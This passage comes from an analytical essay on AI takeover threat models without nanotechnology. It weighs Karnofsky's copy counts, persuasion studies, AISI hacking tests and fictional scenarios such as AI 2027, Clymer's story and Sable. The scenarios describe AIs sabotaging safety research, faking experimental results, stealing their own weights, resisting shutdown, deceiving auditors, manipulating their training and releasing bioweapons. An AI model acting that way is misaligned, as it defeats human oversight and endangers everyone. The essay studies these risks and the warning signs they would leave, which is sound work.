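or about 300 million years. That would be enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

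The total depends heavily on both guesses. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy was about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. At her figure, the same computers could run only 30 million copies. But her central estimate for training was also higher, and Karnofsky noted that using her central figures throughout would give an even larger population of AIs.

Karnofsky treated these copies as a starting point. If each had the skills of a highly paid scientist, programmer or trader, they could earn money and rent more computers. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thought their number could quickly reach billions.

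People might respond by turning off the computers. Karnofsky therefore expected the AIs to set up at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Human allies could be its official owners or tenants, so the authorities would have little reason to look inside. The AIs might instead stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were busy making it money. They might also offer a government something in return for protection.

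From a headquarters, the AIs could earn money, buy more property and recruit more people. They might eventually have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries. People might know that the AIs wanted independence and had broken some laws, yet disagree about how dangerous the AIs were.

The last stage could take much longer. To overpower everyone else, the AIs would have to build a great deal of military equipment, take control of other people's equipment through computer networks, or develop an extremely powerful weapon. Building the equipment would again mean waiting years for factories and robots to multiply. Karnofsky expected people to shorten the wait by putting AIs in charge of companies, robots and perhaps military drones because it was profitable.

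Using fewer AIs might not remove the danger. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky quotes, compared unused computing power to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI might break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then recruit people to rent more. From outside, the operation could look like an ordinary trading firm.

### Do these assumptions hold in 2026?

Companies now use AI widely because it is profitable, as Karnofsky expected. He also assumed that security holes were common. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise concluded from 337 incidents in its 2026 review that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses.

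Karnofsky assumed an AI that could do anything a person could do from a computer, which no current system can do yet. Current systems are much more uneven, and tend to do best at tasks where a computer can check the answer.

Copies are also expensive to rent. In a hacking test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ran for a median of 15.4 hours at a median cost of $168, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, one copy running continuously would cost about $96,000 a year, and 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States. A company using its own computers would presumably pay less. An AI that had to rent computers could keep adding copies only if each one earned more than it cost.

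The assumption that AIs everywhere would join forces is the hardest to verify. Karnofsky needed it to answer people who expect the AIs of rival companies and governments to restrain one another. If AIs serve competing owners faithfully, or have competing aims of their own, their total number matters much less.

### Persuading and paying people

An AI with money could hire people online to rent offices, receive deliveries or open accounts, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario pays someone to handle its parcels. The first jobs could probably start within days and would look ordinary. People would be less willing to do anything obviously illegal or dangerous, so the AI would need to deceive, threaten or persuade them. Karnofsky suggested that it might also make honest promises, telling people that AIs would probably end up in charge and would treat their helpers better.

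The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

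The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Another group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers could win £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the AIs moved people's views by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9.

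The AIs seem to have won mainly by giving people more information. They wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AIs to human length and speed, the AIs did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. An AI might therefore lose much of its advantage in spoken conversation, where it can't deliver information so quickly.

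In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. This suggests AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe, at least when little is at stake.

Most of the effect did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

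An AI could talk to people repeatedly, though nobody yet knows whether that would make the effect last. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week. If 300 million copies held back-to-back 14-minute conversations, they could speak to all five billion working-age people in about four hours. But few people would agree to a long political discussion with a stranger who wasn't paying them, and many would also hear the opposite view from someone they trusted.

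Persuading a few important people might therefore be more useful to an AI than shifting public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets. An engineer who believed that a worrying result was harmless might leave the AI running, and colleagues would see this as an ordinary professional judgement. Building a group that would knowingly keep a dangerous secret would be much harder and probably slower. The AI would depend on every member, and any of them could quit or go to the police.

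### Gaining hold of networks and infrastructure

An AI that broke into computer networks could obtain money, secrets, computing power to run more copies of itself, and control of already automated equipment. Evidence about this route changed more during 2026 than evidence about the others.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI systems on simulated company networks. One test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, AISI estimates. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the model and for Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control systems. A much harder test, Zero Energy, followed in December.

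| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

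The first two networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had stronger protection, including automated security software. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one by forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

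Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting attacks. The network was small and had no real users, and nobody was watching it or responding to the intrusion. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had reported, because they had behaved in ways it had not seen before. Help Net Security reports that AISI also said better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

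The lack of human defenders is probably the test's most important limitation as evidence about takeover. An AI that wants lasting control has to stay hidden or keep its access after people notice. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in separate tests Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses but hardly any better at evasion, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. It also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

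Hiding also gets harder as the AI spreads. Suppose it has a 99% chance of entering any one network unnoticed. If the attempts are independent, its chance of entering 100 networks unnoticed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An AI could attack many networks on the same day, but it would need to be extremely stealthy or finish before defenders could respond.

One participant in the 2023 debate on LessWrong imagined an AI spreading to almost every computer in the world within about a minute. Others replied that defenders find and fix the kind of flaw this would require, and that most badly protected computers don't have the processors to run an advanced AI. But a few data centres might be enough, and the AI could rent them.

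The most capable models mostly run on their developers' computers, where the developers can shut them down. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so stopping every copy would be much harder. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on hacking tasks. It later found a smaller gap, though it did not know whether open-weight models would match the latest advances as quickly.

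Even a successful intrusion might let an AI disrupt an organisation but not run it. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. An attacker can cause an outage like that without gaining authority over the department's staff. An AI that controlled a power grid could threaten people with blackouts, but engineers might disconnect the controls or run equipment by hand, and the AI would need the same electricity. People would see the intrusion as a crime unless they mistook it for a fault.

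### Acquiring authority

An AI's power may be more secure if people give it willingly than if the AI steals it. If an AI makes better decisions than a company's managers, the company has good reason to follow its advice. At first a manager checks each recommendation. Later the manager may approve nearly all of them without checking. Eventually there may be nobody left who understands the business well enough to overrule the AI, which would then be making the decisions even though the manager is still formally in charge.

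One participant in the LessWrong debate imagined a secretive, AI-run hedge fund that buys shares in other companies and votes to let AI make more of their decisions. The companies do better and their share prices rise, so lawmakers would have to act against a profitable business to stop the fund. Another participant pointed out that the Chinese games company NetDragon had already appointed an AI chief executive without much public opposition.

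This route gives the AI budgets, staff, and legal control of buildings and equipment. The AI could also get people to use force for it. Police officers already arrest someone when a computer shows a warrant, so an AI that controlled the records might not need robots to make arrests. In an army, it might choose targets, plan operations or fly drones while officers remained formally in command. Nuclear weapons would probably be the last to come under AI control, because the people responsible for them are extremely cautious.

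An AI would probably need years to acquire authority. Companies would have to learn to trust it, governments would have to change their procedures, and elections happen on fixed dates. An emergency or a war could speed this up. Most of the steps would be legal, and many would be welcome because they brought cheaper goods, better services or higher profits.

The AI would still depend on the people who carried out its orders. Early on, owners and voters could also take back its authority. Doing so would cause more damage as they came to rely on the AI, because switching it off could also stop their factories and payments. One participant in the debate thought even a purpose-built off switch might be little use by then, since using it could hurt people almost as much as it hurt the AI.

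An AI might never need to hide this growth. In another participant's version, data centres run by robots are good investments, so the AI-controlled part of the economy outgrows the rest. It can then outbid everyone else for security services, lobbyists and influence over the media. When it wants land that people are using, it evicts them, much as English landowners did when they enclosed common land. But this route would require a large robot economy, so its final stages would take as long as building the robots.

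### Why start with one country?

The 2023 LessWrong post that listed nanotechnology's five advantages also outlines a takeover without it, assuming that molecular machines don't work and that no AI can become vastly more intelligent than people. In this scenario, the AI first takes over one country, then builds robots that don't need human help, and only then kills everyone with existing kinds of weapons.

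The AI might take control of a government by secretly advising a leader, helping a puppet candidate win an election, running an electronic system of government, or staging a coup. In each case, it would keep a human in public office so that other countries did not realise what had happened. Control of one government would give it police, an army, land, tax revenue, and perhaps nuclear weapons that it could not have obtained directly. Foreign inspectors and investigators would also find it much harder to examine what was happening inside the country.

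Taking over one country would be easier for an AI than taking over the whole world, because governments work differently. In a dictatorship such as North Korea, where one person has most of the power, acting as a secret adviser might be enough. In the United States, the AI might need a candidate who could win elections, and would also have to deal with courts, Congress and the states. Taking over many countries at once would require a different plan for each, and a failure in one could alert the others.

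The AI would then need time to build its robots. Meanwhile, AIs in other countries could take over their own governments and become powerful rivals. The first AI might have to make a deal with them, sabotage them or compete with them for years. If it had nanotechnology, it would probably be too far ahead for this to happen.

The post suggests that the robots might take around a year and that making chips would be the main difficulty. That looks optimistic, because the post also predicts that the robot economy would grow to about the size of the present world economy. A country with a quarter of the world's output would need two doublings to reach that size, and one with 1% would need between six and seven. If each doubling took a year, which is close to Binder's estimate for an economy that puts nearly everything into growth, this would take two to seven years. Converting the country's economy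 to this kind of growth would take more time.

This construction would be difficult to hide. The post suggests building underground, and the AI could also avoid suspicion by making robots that looked useful and peaceful. Participants in the debate disagreed about what other countries would do if they found out. One expected nuclear powers to fight back, as the Allies did against the Nazis. Another thought that any country refusing to use AI would fall behind those that did, so no major power would be both independent of AI and strong enough to resist.

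The persuasion experiments and the network tests fall far short of testing whether an AI could keep control of a country. In the persuasion experiments, a donor made one small decision after a conversation of about ten minutes, and nobody argued the other side. An AI ruling in secret would need officials and soldiers to keep obeying for years, even as they talked to one another, noticed failures and wanted power for themselves. In Zero Energy, the models won once they obtained the details of a single administrator's account. A ruling AI would have to keep its access while security staff changed passwords, replaced machines and looked for intruders.

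An AI that took power this way would also have to deal with droughts, strikes, budget disputes and foreign crises it had not planned for. The 2026 results make it more believable that an AI could recruit helpers or break into a ministry, which might be enough to start such a takeover. They are much weaker evidence that it could stay in power for the years it would need to build its robots.

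## How fast and how visible is takeover in scenarios written without nanotechnology?

Several writers have described complete takeovers in which the AI doesn't start with molecular machines, often with a date for each event. These stories can be compared fairly directly with the nanotechnology scenario, but because they are invented, their dates show what the writers assumed rather than how long a real takeover would take.

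Most of the writers caution that their scenarios are not predictions. Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, calls his story a nightmare rather than a prediction, and doesn't expect AI to progress as fast as he portrays. In *Resources for Part II*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a few choices in a story can make the whole sequence unlikely, even if each may look plausible. For example, a plot with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening as written. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the events leading to it.

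*AI 2027* (2025) is more ambitious, because the AI Futures Project, the research group that produced it, was trying to predict accurately. However, the group also explored many other versions of the scenario and isn't particularly attached to this one.

The stories are also not independent of one another. Clymer thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, both of the AI Futures Project, for conversations that inspired his story, so when two of the stories agree, it may only be because their writers had talked.

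### Building first and attacking later

In the simplest scenario, a three-step one from 2023, an AI takes over one country, builds robots there for about a year, and then kills everyone. The scenario gives no dates for the first and last steps. Most of the robots would operate existing machinery rather than fight, and the AI would need enough hidden robots and data centres to survive retaliation. It would attack with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. The AI is most exposed while it is building, when other countries could bomb whatever they found.

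*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI also builds first, but with public support. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AIs to do AI research. By September 2027, its newest model, Agent-4, has its own goals and quietly does poor work on any safety research that might expose it.

OpenBrain finds some evidence against Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. In October, a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

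Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins over officials by being extremely useful. By December it could perhaps stage an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps building trust. Looking back, the narrator says December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each convince their own country's military that the other is building terrifying weapons. Both countries respond by creating special economic zones, where AI plans the construction and governments waive most regulations. Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the two AIs agree to merge into a single successor, and the public takes this for a peace deal. The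 robot economy grows until people are in its way. In mid-2030, the AI kills them with biological weapons and drones.

### Attacking while the AI still needs people

In Clymer's story, an AI named U3 attacks early because it fears other AIs. U3 belongs to a fictional company, OpenEye, and has been hiding its aims for some time. In March 2026, it secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centres and starts faking the results of safety experiments. It lets foreign spies steal a copy of it, and other copies earn money online and buy processors. U3 also founds biotechnology companies. Their employees, who take orders through earpieces, are making biological weapons but think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

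Meanwhile, U3 plants false intelligence that leads the United States and China into war. It releases the weapons about two weeks after the fighting starts. (Clymer puts the start of the war in July 2026 and the release in June, so one of these dates must be a mistake.) U3 already has hidden bases on every major continent, and it recruits criminal gangs and cults to work in them in return for protection from disease. Russia surrenders. The United States and China fight on, but can't replace the weapons they use up.

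By January 2027, only 3% of people are alive, and U3's soldiers are rounding them up. By 2031, robots outnumber human workers and U3 no longer needs people. It keeps the survivors in glass domes because it still has a trace of its original morality.

Readers of the three-step scenario had already discussed this kind of plan. One suggested that an AI could weaken civilisation until nobody was a threat and deal with the survivors later, rather than kill everyone at once. Another replied that this would be riskier, because people would have time to work out what was happening and rebel. In Clymer's story, people do work it out, but too late to win.

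The AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called Sable, is more careful to preserve the people it needs. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable first acts against its developer, Galvanic, during a 16-hour test on mathematical problems. It knows that Galvanic will train it to repeat whatever thoughts helped it solve the problems, so it mixes in thoughts that it wants its future copies to have. It could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but that would have attracted too much attention.

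When Galvanic's corporate customers start using Sable, its copies begin working together. They steal the file that contains the model and run it on 2,000 processors that Galvanic doesn't know about. Over about five months, they gather money, human helpers and influence, then start sabotaging rival AI projects. Sable can't reach some military projects, so it looks for a way to weaken people without destroying the industry it depends on.

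Sable chooses an engineered disease whose patients need treatments designed by a smaller version of itself, so it can decide whom to save. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. Factories begin building humanoid robots to replace the missing workers, and nobody resists automation anymore.

Three years after Galvanic first ran it, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself more intelligent without changing its goals. It becomes superintelligent and develops the first tools for molecular manufacturing in about a week. The book therefore includes nanotechnology, but Sable doesn't use it to take over.

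### Settling for a deal

A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down.

In September 2027, Agent-4 expects people to discover its aims, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese AI becomes its ally. After a leaked memo causes a public outcry, the American government has Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, test each other. Officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. China decides to freeze its own copies too, but first Agent-4 secretly sends itself to computers around the world. In November, it publishes itself online for anyone to run and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than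 a dozen countries, including Russia and India, start using it, and many nations let it choose targets for their drones and missiles.

Even with this help, the two hostile AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Waiting would lower that chance, because the United States has far more computing power and is quickly improving Elara-3, which is on humanity's side. In December, the hostile AIs offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts and tells the White House, but everyone else hears only about an arms control treaty. Humanity survives but gives up most of the universe, so this is at most a partial takeover.

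### How long does each takeover last?

The table below counts from the AI's first hostile step, meaning the first thing it does to gain power against its developer's wishes.

| Scenario | Time to control | Time to self-sufficiency | Last chance to stop the AI | Main physical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario | About a week | About a week | Unstated; perhaps while it still needs laboratories | Molecular machines |
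| Three-step scenario | Unstated | Unstated, but includes about a year of building robots | Unstated; most exposed while building robots | One country's government, robots, then biological and nuclear weapons and drones |
| Clymer | About 10 months | About 5 years | Early 2026, before the war | Human workers and soldiers, biological weapons, later robots |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 3 to 4 months | Unstated, but less than 3 years | December 2027 | Human workers, robots, then biological weapons and drones |
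| Sable | No clear date | Just over 3 years | No clear date | Human helpers, an engineered disease, robots, then molecular machines |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 scenario | Never; a deal after about 3 months | Unstated | Unstated | Weapons belonging to governments, with biological weapons in reserve |

In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, the AI gains control and becomes self-sufficient at almost the same time. In the scenarios without nanotechnology that give dates, the AI takes roughly three to five years to become self-sufficient but can gain control within months. Ten months is still more than 40 times as long as the week in Yudkowsky's scenario.

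The times to control are imprecise because they depend on what counts as control. In *AI 2027*, people have probably lost their last chance by the end of 2027, but the AI still sees an open coup as risky at that point. It becomes common knowledge only in late 2029 that the AIs could easily overpower humanity. By that stricter standard, gaining control takes more than two years.

In all these stories, the AI relies on people until it can sustain itself. Agent-5 pays them high salaries, U3 uses protection and threats, and Sable keeps enough of them alive to maintain its computers. None of the AIs waits for robots before starting to seize power. Leaving out nanotechnology therefore delays the AI's self-sufficiency much more than it delays the loss of human control.

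### Where does the remaining speed come from?

Instead of nanotechnology, Clymer's story relies on a kind of biological weapon that researchers in 2024 thought was at least a decade away. U3, the AI in the story, develops it in about four months. Clymer accepts that slow experiments would be the AI's main difficulty, since many take days, so U3 runs thousands in parallel and does much of the testing in simulation. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for expecting nanotechnology within a week, so anyone who doubts that thinking can replace most experiments should also doubt Clymer's four months.

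Clymer's robots also multiply quickly. In August 2026, people in his story outnumber robots by a million to one, which implies about 8,000 robots. About 240 million people are alive the following January. If half of them were working in 2031, robots would have to multiply about 15,000-fold to outnumber those workers. That is nearly 14 doublings in about five years, or one every four to five months. If U3 employed only a million people, seven doublings would be enough, or one every eight or nine months.

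Even the slower rate is faster than the annual doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect at first. The faster rate is near the top of Binder's range for an automated economy that puts everything into growth. U3 has hidden stores of equipment and doesn't have to maintain anyone's standard of living, but it starts with a wrecked world and few skilled workers, so five years looks optimistic for the AI.

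*AI 2027* relies on both superintelligence and a fast increase in robot production. By the end of 2028, its factories make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible two years later. The comparison is rough because a superintelligence designs and runs the factories in *AI 2027*, and the robots there may not all be humanoids.

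The last part of the build-up would have to be faster still. According to *AI 2027*, a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, and sooner if it could trade with people. The AI Futures Project also says economic growth in the story speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so this would mean doubling every seven or eight months.

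At that rate, robot production would not quite quadruple between the end of 2028 and early 2030, reaching three or four million robots a month. That seems far too few for the robot economy to have filled all of its zones and large parts of the ocean by then, as it does in the scenario. A side note in *AI 2027* suggests that doubling times might eventually fall to weeks, or even to half a day with engineered algae. The plot seems to depend on some of this later speed, which would bring it close to nanotechnology again.

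The Sable story is slow for a different reason. Sable has the same problem as its developers, because further training might change its goals. It therefore stays below superintelligence for three years and has to use diseases, robots and people. Once it solves this problem, molecular engineering takes about a week, so Yudkowsky's old timetable is almost unchanged except that it starts three years later.

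Sable also begins with some abilities that current AIs lack. In the book, 200,000 processors work together as something like a single mind, which thinks in lists of numbers. Even if each list held no more meaning than one English word, its thinking on the first night would take a person about 14,000 years, according to quotations in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario*. AI in Context made a video version with an AI more like today's, which reasons in words and runs as separate copies, partly to show that a dangerous situation might not need a major breakthrough in how AI works.

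The three-step scenario assumes a single year of robot building, without superintelligence or nanotechnology to justify that speed. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs have neither fast robot growth nor a decisive new weapon, and making enough special chips to enforce their deal takes nearly a year. The hostile AIs rate their chances as low, which is consistent with these limits but also reflects the strength of their rivals.

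### What do people see?

A slower takeover gives people more to see, but they may not understand it.

| Scenario | The public | The developer | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario | Nothing until the attack | Unstated | Nothing until the attack |
| Three-step scenario | A human leader who seems to be in charge | Unstated | A robot build-up, if the AI fails to hide it |
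| Clymer | A whistleblower's warning, a war, then a pandemic | Faked evidence of loyalty | Warnings from rival AIs, and false intelligence |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A leaked memo, then new wealth and robots | Signs of sabotage, then reassuring results | The same memo, then excellent advice from the AI |
| Sable | A pandemic that seems to be one researcher's fault, then helpful robots | Good results in mathematics | The pandemic; little else stated |
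| AI Futures Project, 2026 scenario | A leaked memo, an openly published AI and an international crisis | Evidence of hostile goals | Test results, and offers of help from the AI itself |

In *AI 2027*, the AI relies less on secrecy and more on public approval than in the other stories. Everyone can see the factories, and many people invest in them or work there. The AI has to hide only its purpose. By 2028, people joke about the safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. As long as people like what the robots do, each extra month of construction makes them trust the AI more.

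The AI Futures Project deliberately gave Agent-5 no power to hypnotise people with words. It thinks the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, but this seems too strong. Before Agent-5 exists, officials have read a memo calling its predecessor, Agent-4, hostile, and the public has read about the memo in the newspaper. Two changed votes on the committee would have stopped the use of Agent-4. An ordinary lobbyist might have trouble keeping officials' trust for more than two years. However, Agent-5 gives better advice than anyone else, and officials are afraid of losing to China.

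In the Sable story, everyone can see the pandemic but not that the AI caused it, because the evidence points to a researcher who ignored his AI's warnings. People then welcome the AI's help, devoting every available processor in the world to running Sable-mini because it designs the cures. The attack gives the AI more computing power and removes opposition to robots.

Clymer's scenario keeps more of the secrecy of older scenarios. The AI, U3, hides its bases under canopies and uses the war to distract and weaken its strongest opponents. By the time it reveals itself to governments, a fifth of humanity is dead.

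In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 hides its part in its own theft but later claims openly that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American power. Some governments believe this, and others take the risk because they fear falling behind.

Without nanotechnology, it is much harder for an AI to hide what it is building. In most of these stories, it hides its intentions instead, or people have something else to worry about. This takes longer than releasing invisible machines. The AI in *AI 2027* is willing to wait because each month makes it more certain of winning, but in the other two scenarios that date the takeover, the AIs hurry because they fear rivals.

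### Criticism of the timetables

One reader of Clymer's story objected that people could not make a biological weapon without knowing it, that a pandemic from nowhere would turn an enraged public against AI, and that 3% of humanity could not run the industries an AI needs.

Clymer's plot partly answers the first two objections. The laboratory workers notice that something has gone badly wrong, but by then they have done most of the work. People first suspect that the pandemic is connected with the war, and when they learn the truth they attack the AI. The objection about industry is the most serious. The survivors outnumber the tens of millions of people that Cotra thinks today's AIs rely on, but they are hungry, scattered and mostly untrained. Clymer doesn't explain who makes new processors before 2031, though U3 might get by on the ones it has if they last long enough.

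Clymer also answered such doubts in advance. He admitted that his guesses were probably "wildly off", and asked readers who thought the experiments would take too long to remember that a superintelligence would plan better than a young programmer writing at the weekend. But one could defend almost any timetable this way, however short. Clymer worked out a detailed ending because he was unhappy about relying on unexplained superintelligence. The dates he gave for his war have passed without one, but this is little evidence against the plot, because he never expected AI to improve so quickly.

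The main dispute about *AI 2027* is over bottlenecks. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes two kinds that sceptics expect. A shortage of computing power could slow AI research, and the time needed to build factories and satisfy regulators could slow AI's effects on the economy.

In *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power slows AI research. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people and speed up research on algorithms about 50 times, but they would achieve far more with enough computers for their experiments. The AI still goes from being the best programmer in March to superintelligence in December. Governments waive regulations to overcome the physical bottleneck, and companies convert existing factories as they did in the Second World War.

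The wartime record supports only part of this, since building a new industry still took years. The AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligent management would make the process much faster, which is reasonable but untested. If each round of construction took twice as long, Agent-5 could still gain political control in 2027, because that requires no new factories. But it would have to delay killing people or find another way to survive without them.

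The AI Futures Project has revised its dates, mainly the date when the story begins. When it published the scenario, one of its forecasters already had a median estimate of 2030 for an AI better at coding than the best people. In July 2025, the group pushed its median back by a year and a half. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a recommendation rather than a forecast, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments delay it.

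A later start wouldn't necessarily make takeover slower. In its 2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project says events would probably unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how quickly AI improves after reaching human level than on when it gets there. The physical stage might even be shorter, since robot makers would have had more time to expand.

Kokotajlo himself finds the 2026 scenario, in which a few months of upheaval are followed by a grand treaty, a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, where participants act out such crises. The exercises are weak support for the timetable, because the players are also making up what happens. He also admits a flaw in the other ending of *AI 2027*, in which people shut down Agent-4 and it gives up. He thinks a real AI in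 that position would probably find some way to resist.

Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to defend their dates, since they claim to predict only the ending. On another page of their supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they accept that extra years could help, but only if people used them to change course. For example, governments could require laboratories to check the DNA they make for known dangers, or greatly improve internet security so that AIs have fewer places to hide.

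## What warning signs should appear, and would people recognise them?

Without nanotechnology, an AI preparing to survive without people would have to do a great deal of physical work. In a post for AI Impacts, Heninger thought people would notice this work. He argued that it may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making computer chips or running its own power grid. People could then get a warning without first finding out the AI's goals.

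A visible event becomes a warning sign only when somebody sees it as a reason to suspect a takeover. Until then, there is no opportunity to intervene.

### What each route would leave behind

Building enough robots to replace human industry would leave the most evidence, because it would require new factories, power connections, metal and precision gearboxes, and many people would handle the orders. Chip purchases may be the easiest to watch because so few companies make advanced processors. The sellers would know if an unknown customer ordered 100,000 of them.

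An AI that worked through people or computer networks would leave smaller traces. The table gives some likely examples.

| Route | What might show | Who might see it first | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and factories | Building sites, power connections, orders for chips and gearboxes | Suppliers, grid operators, planning officials, satellite analysts | A growing company |
| Hired or persuaded people | Unexplained money, an employer nobody has met | The recruits, banks, police | Remote work or ordinary fraud |
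| Computer networks | Intrusions, stolen passwords, unexplained use of processors | Security staff at the victim or the AI's developer | Criminal hackers or a fault |
| Authority | Managers who approve an AI's decisions without checking them | Employees, auditors, shareholders | Good advice |
| Engineered disease | Orders for DNA and laboratory equipment, then illness | DNA suppliers, laboratory staff, doctors | Medical research, then a natural outbreak |
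| Molecular machines | A few parcels of protein | Laboratory staff, couriers | Ordinary research |

Failed early attempts would be a warning sign on any of these routes. A recruit might go to the police, for example, or a security team might find a stolen copy of the AI running on rented computers.

The clearest signs would tend to come late. An AI can start by hiring people and breaking into networks, which leaves little to see, while factories take longer. In both *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, people have probably lost their last chance to stop the AI before it has large numbers of robots.

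Some of the most important evidence might exist only inside the company that developed the AI. If AIs made their headquarters on its servers, as Karnofsky suggested they might, they would not have to buy any chips, and the electricity bill would look normal. He also thought a huge population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground, or be split across several sites. Counting buildings would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many AIs were working against people.

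Karnofsky also imagined AIs helping manufacturers build robots with hidden back doors that would let the AIs take control of them later. The factory would be completely visible, but to find the danger, someone would have to search the robots' software for a flaw that a very capable programmer had hidden. Heninger's argument works well for detecting that a factory exists, but it doesn't help much with finding out who will control its products.

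### Visible factories, unclear intentions

Heninger thought people would notice an AI practising to manage without humans, but he said they might also ask it to practise. For example, they might have an AI design von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves, to test whether it could reproduce its own supply chain. Heninger called this an obviously dangerous request.

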